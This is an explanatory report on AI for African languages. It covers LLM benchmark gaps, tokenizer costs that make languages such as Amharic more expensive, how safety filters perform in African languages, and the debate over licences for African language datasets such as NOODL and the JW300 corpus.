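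Azime and colleagues single out translation into African languages as notably hard. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 had their lowest scores on this task, but the other models did not. The tasks are also scored on different scales, so GPT-4.1's 47.3 for translation and 59.9 for maths don't show which was harder.

AfroBench takes three of its tasks from *IrokoBench*, so it is not a fully independent check on those results. Both sets of results are also old. *IrokoBench* tested models from 2024, and AfroBench tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which date from early 2025 or before. Newer models have since replaced them, and the gap between English and African languages may well have narrowed. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, at the same size, the average score for African languages rose by nine points while the English score fell slightly.

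Averages also hide large differences between African languages. When Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in Swahili, it reliably replied in Swahili, but when they prompted it in Fon, Oromo or Bambara, it often failed or switched to English. Across the 14 languages, its topic-sorting scores tended to be higher for languages with more web text (a rank correlation of 0.85).

The readiness report used such results, along with speaker numbers, web text and national AI policies, to rate 15 languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, "fully ready" for inclusion in AI safety tests. The rating does not mean that AI systems are safe to use in those languages.

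### Why some languages cost more

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens, which an LLM then processes. Strings that were common in the tokenizer's training text become single tokens, while rare ones break into several. Companies usually charge by the token, so a text that breaks into more tokens is more expensive to process. More tokens also slow the model's answers and reduce how much text it can handle at once.

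In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026), who works for the company CipherSense AI, compared 11 tokenizers on translations of the same sentences. The o200k tokenizer that OpenAI uses for GPT-5 produced 1.22 tokens per English word and 8.97 per Amharic word, while the tokenizer for Google's Gemma 4 produced 1.23 and 3.04.

Somide concludes from these figures that the same content costs 7.4 times as much in Amharic as in English on GPT-5. That is probably too high, because one Amharic word often expresses what takes several in English, so a translation needs fewer words. If 750 Amharic words were enough to translate 1,000 English ones, the translation would use about 6,700 tokens, 5.5 times as many as the English text. The same problem affects the figures for isiZulu and Kinyarwanda. Somide acknowledges that counting by words can distort comparisons with such languages, but doesn't correct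 the cost estimates for it.

Still, both tokenizers split the same Amharic text, so the difference in token counts comes from the tokenizers themselves. It also shows that the extra tokens are not inevitable. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged its tokenizer's vocabulary and trained the tokenizer on more languages. For Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, the average number of tokens per word fell from 9.3 times the English figure to 3.2 times. Hausa, which is written in Latin script, needs only 1.35 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5.

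Cost and accuracy are separate problems. Across 15 languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between how many extra tokens a language needs and GPT-4o's scores on the three *IrokoBench* tasks. GPT-4o averaged 59.3% in Amharic, the most expensive of the 15, and 37.0% in Wolof, which needs about 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English. A better tokenizer would make Amharic cheaper but probably wouldn't help Wolof much, because models have very little Wolof text to learn from.

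### Do safety filters work in African languages?

Companies can use a filter, a separate model, to check a chatbot's answers against safety rules before users see them. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested eight filters and seven general-purpose LLMs in English and ten African languages. None of the researchers lists a Masakhane affiliation. They started with questions that 155 health workers, teachers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google project. They used GPT-5 to turn the questions into rules for a chatbot, and two other LLMs to write conversations in which the chatbot followed or broke those rules. They then used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into the African languages.

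The best filter in English, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, had an F1 of 97.3, which fell to 78.3 when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language. It scored 84.9 with English rules and African-language conversations, so its operators would do better to keep the rules in English, though this was not true of every filter. A larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 95.1 to 52.0. Only PolyGuard did better in African languages than in English, and it was weak in both (60.9 and 58.3).

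Translation errors probably explain part of the drop. A bad translation can make a rule unclear or a harmful answer look harmless, so that even a perfect filter would misjudge it. The team removed translations with low automatic scores, which cut the Igbo test from 388 items to 98. But native speakers checked only four of the ten languages, with one person reading 20 items in each. Translation errors alone can't easily explain the large drops, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

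Lower accuracy, higher cost and weaker filters also harm different people. A wrong answer harms the user who trusts it. The clinic or start-up that runs the service is the first to pay the higher token bill, and it may switch to English or give up. A weak filter can harm people who never used the chatbot, for example by letting through hate speech about them. A company could fix any one of these problems without fixing the other two.

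### What translated questions miss

Most of the LLM tests began as English questions. AfriMMLU's questions come from a set that students in the United States gathered from free online sources. The *IrokoBench* team kept five subjects that they considered culturally neutral and easy to translate, partly because many African schools teach technical subjects only in English or French. Using the same questions in each language makes it easy to compare a model's results across languages. But the tests can't show whether the model can answer questions about local crops, courts or illnesses, or follow someone who switches between Yoruba and English mid-sentence.

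The English scores may be too high as well. The original questions had been public for years, while the African translations were new, so part of the gap could come from models memorising English answers in training. Poor translations can also lower the African scores. Azime and colleagues attribute some of the low translation scores in Yoruba to known faults in FLORES-200, a widely used set of translated sentences.

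*MasakhaNER 2.0* avoids some of these problems because much of its text comes from local news written in the languages it covers, and more than half of the names traceable to a country are African. Speakers could likewise write reasoning and knowledge tests from scratch in their own languages. But the results would be harder to compare between languages, because a lower score in Wolof than in Hausa might only mean that the Wolof questions were harder.

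## Who gains from African language data, and can licences change that?

Masakhane's main datasets carry standard open licences, which let anyone reuse the data on stated conditions. Some African lawyers and researchers argue that setting the same conditions for everyone favours rich companies, which can turn the data into products first. In 2024 they launched a licence that requires more of users in rich countries. Few datasets use it so far, and a company can often avoid it by finding or recording other data.

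### Equal terms for unequal users

Chijioke Okorie, who teaches law at the University of Pretoria, and Marivate, who co-founded the Masakhane Research Foundation, use an example from Masakhane's own work in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (2024). The MakerereNLP project collected text and speech in languages of Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya, and some of the speech came from unpaid volunteers. The project's licence allows commercial use, so a company could build a product from the speech data and sell it to the volunteers who made the recordings.

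Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, blame the inequity on licences that give everyone the same terms. A research group in Kenya and a large American company can download the same dataset, but the company has the processors and engineers to release a product first. Melissa Omino, of Strathmore University in Nairobi, says in *The NOODL license* that African developers are then "relegated to data collectors". Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl*, a report for the organisation Open Future, adds that the company may take over the market before local developers finish their products.

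For legal support, Okorie and Omino cite a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court held that copyright law could not make blind readers get permission for books as if they were in the same position as sighted readers. The judgment supports treating people differently, but it removed a restriction from a disadvantaged group, whereas the kind of licence Okorie and Omino want adds a restriction for everybody else.

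Two illustrative stories of harm draw on conversations with African researchers and start-ups between 2019 and 2024. In one, four women label names and parts of speech in 20 languages, their funder releases the work under a licence with no conditions, and a large technology company uses it for a translation tool that local schools can't afford. In the other, two Kenyans build a dataset of crop images with a grant whose funder expects the project to support itself financially, and no standard licence helps them do that.

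Okorie and Omino name no real company that did this with a Masakhane dataset. The dataset in the first story resembles *MasakhaNER 2.0*, which also covers 20 languages, but labelled names alone would not be enough to build a translation tool. Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen come closest to a real case in the *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026*. They state that LLMs are trained on MasakhaNER and MAFAND-MT, while speakers can reach what the models learned only through paid services. This is very plausible, since both datasets are public. But MAFAND-MT has only a few thousand sentences in most of its languages, a tiny part of an LLM's training data, so it would be hard to show that it contributed much to a product.

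The argument also combines two different losses. Speakers lose if they can't afford the product, and African developers lose if a foreign product takes their market. A free service such as Google Translate can hurt the developers while helping the speakers.

### Masakhane's own use of JW300

Masakhane has itself used other people's text without permission. Most of its 2020 translation systems were trained on JW300, a corpus of text that belonged to the Jehovah's Witnesses. The corpus was on OPUS, a public website for parallel corpora, so many volunteers probably assumed they could use it freely. Lawyers at Strathmore's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) then found that the Witnesses' website prohibited text and data mining (using software to copy and analyse large amounts of material).

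Masakhane's organisers asked for permission to use the JW300 dataset, and its owners refused. According to *Masakhane: Use of the JW300 Dataset for Natural Language Processing*, a legal case study, the community had to stop using the dataset, halt translation projects and give up sharing models trained on it.

The case study dates CIPIT's audit to 2023, but an audit that year could not have caused JW300's removal, because the corpus was already gone by June 2022. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos, 2022) reported by then that JW300 was unavailable because its distributors had no permission from the copyright holders. *Open but Incompatible* (Van Gassen, 2026) says that OPUS removed the corpus after the audit, which would put the audit in 2022 or earlier. The earlier date seems likelier, because the case study has a clear error elsewhere. It counts all of JW300's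 300 or so languages as African, when only 101 were.

The volunteers did some of what Okorie and Omino criticise companies for doing. They took text that others had produced and used it for a purpose the owners did not want. Unlike the companies, the volunteers sold nothing, shared their results with everyone and stopped when the owners refused. But a company that follows MakerereNLP's licence has the creators' permission, which Masakhane never had for JW300.

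After the refusal, the effort moved to newly made data, such as Kencorpus, a collection of Kenyan language data built with local communities. Copyright was one reason for the change, and another was that the volunteers already knew models trained on JW300 did badly on everyday text. New data can still have copyright problems. MAFAND-MT's translators worked from news articles, and a newspaper normally keeps its rights in an article when someone translates it.

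Palen-Michel and colleagues found a safer source in Voice of America, whose own articles are in the public domain because US government employees write them. They collected over 2.8 million articles in 44 languages, including Hausa, Shona and Amharic, and filtered out reports from commercial news agencies. But the collection does not pair sentences with their translations, so it could not simply replace JW300.

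### The mining rules Masakhane could not rely on

Some countries let researchers mine text without the owner's permission. A 2019 European Union directive contains two copyright exceptions for mining. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine works for scientific research, even if a website's terms forbid it. Anyone may mine works for any purpose, including profit, unless the owner has opted out. German courts have accepted an opt-out written into a website's terms. The United States has a more general rule, fair use, under which courts consider whether a use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market.

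According to the case study, most African countries have neither a clear copyright exception for data mining nor fair use. Each Masakhane member's legal risk therefore depended on where they lived. A doctoral student at a German university might have mined the Jehovah's Witnesses' website legally, while a volunteer in Nairobi who ran the same notebook had no clear rule to rely on.

Even under European law, Masakhane might not have counted as a research organisation, because it was then an informal network. An exception for mining also doesn't allow anyone to publish the whole corpus for download, as OPUS had done.

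### What a Nairobi start-up and an American company owe

Most African language datasets carry Creative Commons licences. Under CC0, creators give up their rights as far as the law allows. CC BY requires users to credit the creators, and CC BY-SA also requires them to license any adapted versions they share on the same terms. Okorie and Omino list CC BY for MasakhaNER and two other Masakhane projects, and CC BY-SA for MakerereNLP.

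Their alternative is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which they wrote with other lawyers and researchers and launched at the 2024 Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar. NOODL treats every country that the World Bank does not class as high-income as a developing country. These are the main conditions for a Nairobi start-up and a US company that adapt and share the same dataset:

| Licence | Nairobi start-up | US company |
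|---|---|---|
| CC0 | None | None |
| CC BY | Credit the creators | Credit the creators |
| CC BY-SA | Credit the creators; share adapted data on the same terms | Credit the creators; share adapted data on the same terms |
| NOODL | Credit the creators; share adapted data on similar terms, within developing countries | Credit the creators; share adapted data on similar terms; provide a payment or other benefit before use |

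The benefit can be money, but the dataset's provider can also ask for computing power, training or a share in the work of building the product. The geographic limit in the table comes from CIPIT's project page, *NOODL*. A fuller summary, CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, suggests that a start-up may send data to a rich country if it first checks where the recipient is.

The table leaves out limits on commercial use because accounts of them conflict. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell their products only outside the developing world. On their account, a Nairobi start-up could sell an app for Dholuo, also called Luo, in London but not in Kisumu, where its customers are. Tarkowski finds no general limit on commercial use in the licence's text. He is probably right, because CIPIT lists no such limit among the licence's conditions and takes it from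 a separate explanatory document. Okorie and Omino presumably wanted to stop firms from charging communities for their own data. But a start-up that follows their account may drop the dataset and leave its home market to a foreign company.

The line between insiders and outsiders is also unclear. Okorie and Omino write of users "in or from" developing countries, while CIPIT defines the recipient as both a citizen and a resident of one. By CIPIT's definition, a Kenyan studying in Germany would be an outsider.

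NOODL inspired the Esethu licence from Lelapa AI, a South African company that Abbott co-founded. Lelapa made Esethu distinguish between Africa and the rest of the world instead, because developing countries also differ in power. ViXSD, a South African speech dataset, uses this licence. GhanaNLP, which works on Ghanaian languages, makes no such distinction. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) presents five datasets under a non-commercial licence, so a start-up in Accra and Google both need written permission to sell a product built with them.

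### Does NOODL work?

NOODL's first critics were supporters of open data, who feared that it would close off a shared resource. Tarkowski replies that everyone can still use the data, and that requiring companies to agree on a benefit brings them into contact with speakers they would otherwise ignore. But this requirement applies to everyone in a high-income country, including a student in Portugal, who has less to offer than Google and no legal department to negotiate the terms.

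Tarkowski objects that companies in China get the terms meant for developing countries, even though China has some of the world's biggest AI developers. If the World Bank reclassified China as high-income, users there would still have five years to comply, according to CIPIT. Esethu avoids this problem, but it groups a university in Nepal with one in Boston. Okorie and Omino accept that geography is only one possible basis for setting licence terms, which they suggest could also vary by sector.

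There has been little chance to see how NOODL works in practice. In April 2026 Tarkowski knew of one dataset that used it, but there were already more. Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) had offered clips from Ugandan radio stations under NOODL since January. The Collective, a platform where owners can share data and control who uses it, also lists a 2,154-line corpus in French and Mada, a language of Cameroon. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) refers users of its Setswana corpus to NOODL's website and requires commercial users to deal directly with the corpus's creators.

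The first dataset released under the NOODL licence was DhoNam, 51 hours of Dholuo speech from 59 people. Community representatives helped choose the licence after learning about the alternatives. NOODL makes offering a benefit a condition of use, but Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025) says only that users from developed countries are "encouraged" to offer benefits such as scholarships or translation tools. The dataset page also bars users from passing the dataset on, which NOODL allows.

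NOODL also does not guarantee that benefits reach the speakers. A company owes the benefits to the dataset's provider, and the licence does not require a community vote on what to ask for. However, contributors can use a form called the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet to record their work and agree on percentage shares.

Enforcing a licence is even harder. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that once a dataset is public, its creators may be unable to trace who uses it. They want governments to set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. DhoNam's ban on passing on the recordings could help a little, because users then have to get them from one place.

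The law may also let a company ignore the licence. If a US court treats training a model as fair use, the company doesn't need copyright permission, though it may still be bound by terms it accepted when it downloaded the data. Copyright exceptions that might have helped Masakhane use JW300 could therefore weaken NOODL. An exception limited to non-commercial research would reduce this conflict, since it could cover the volunteers' experiments but not a company's product.

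### More licences, more conflicts

Van Gassen checked the licences of more than 20 families of African language corpora and found that some cannot legally go into the same published dataset. CC BY-SA requires the combined dataset to allow commercial use, which CC BY-NC forbids. Some licence labels were also misleading. Google presents its African speech collection WAXAL as CC BY, but the collection's Hugging Face page contradicts this. Another corpus, Tanzil, was labelled CC BY despite a ban on sharing adapted versions, which would include annotated text.

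NOODL adds to these conflicts because CC BY-SA forbids adding a duty to provide benefits. Researchers apparently could not combine MakerereNLP's speech with DhoNam and publish the result under either licence. Okorie and Omino recognise the problem and call for tools that show which licences are compatible.

These conflicts mainly burden people who publish data. A company that privately trains a model on both collections publishes no combined dataset, and whether the model counts as an adapted version of the data is unsettled. Masakhane's members have to work out the terms because they share what they make.

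In *It's the NOODL License* (2025), Okorie reports that many people at her workshops used open licences without fully understanding them. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (2026), Kolobe and Monyebodi assessed the legal risk of 249 African NLP projects and rated 60 as high, 144 as medium and 45 as low. These ratings partly reflect unclear licences and missing legal checks, so a high-risk project has not necessarily broken the law.

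### Money from the companies

Even a licence that everyone obeyed would give speakers little bargaining power if a company could get similar data elsewhere. The DhoNam team recorded its 51 hours in about two months, and a large company could easily pay for as much. Google and its African partners have already released Dholuo speech under an open licence as part of WAXAL. If WAXAL's terms are as Google describes them, an American company can use that speech without owing Dholuo speakers any benefit. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* says that its partners "retain ownership of the data they collected", but ownership gives them little control over data that everyone already has permission to use.

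Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab help fund the Hub's grants, and both companies can use whatever the grantees release openly. Tarkowski reports that, in Okorie's experience, organisations that fund African datasets typically require CC0, a requirement that sets the licence terms before speakers have recorded anything.

There is still a good case for taking the money, which can pay speakers for their work. Without it, some languages would probably get no usable data. Holding data back has drawbacks too. When researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for language data, the broadcaster said they would first have to arrange a licence because the data might have commercial value. Okorie and Marivate credit openness with helping African NLP to grow, and report that users had downloaded Kencorpus more than 500,000 times.

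Meta and the Mozilla Foundation funded the work on licences by two of the critics, Okorie and Omino, and Mozilla also commissioned a report by a third, Tarkowski. Accepting corporate grants is consistent with their position, because they ask funders to let grantees choose from several licences instead of prescribing one.

With that freedom, a Hub grantee could release a benchmark under CC BY, since a benchmark becomes more useful as more people run it, and release voice recordings under NOODL. Google or Microsoft could still use the recordings if they gave something back. For a small language, though, a company might decide negotiating was not worth the trouble, and the speakers would get neither the product nor the benefit.
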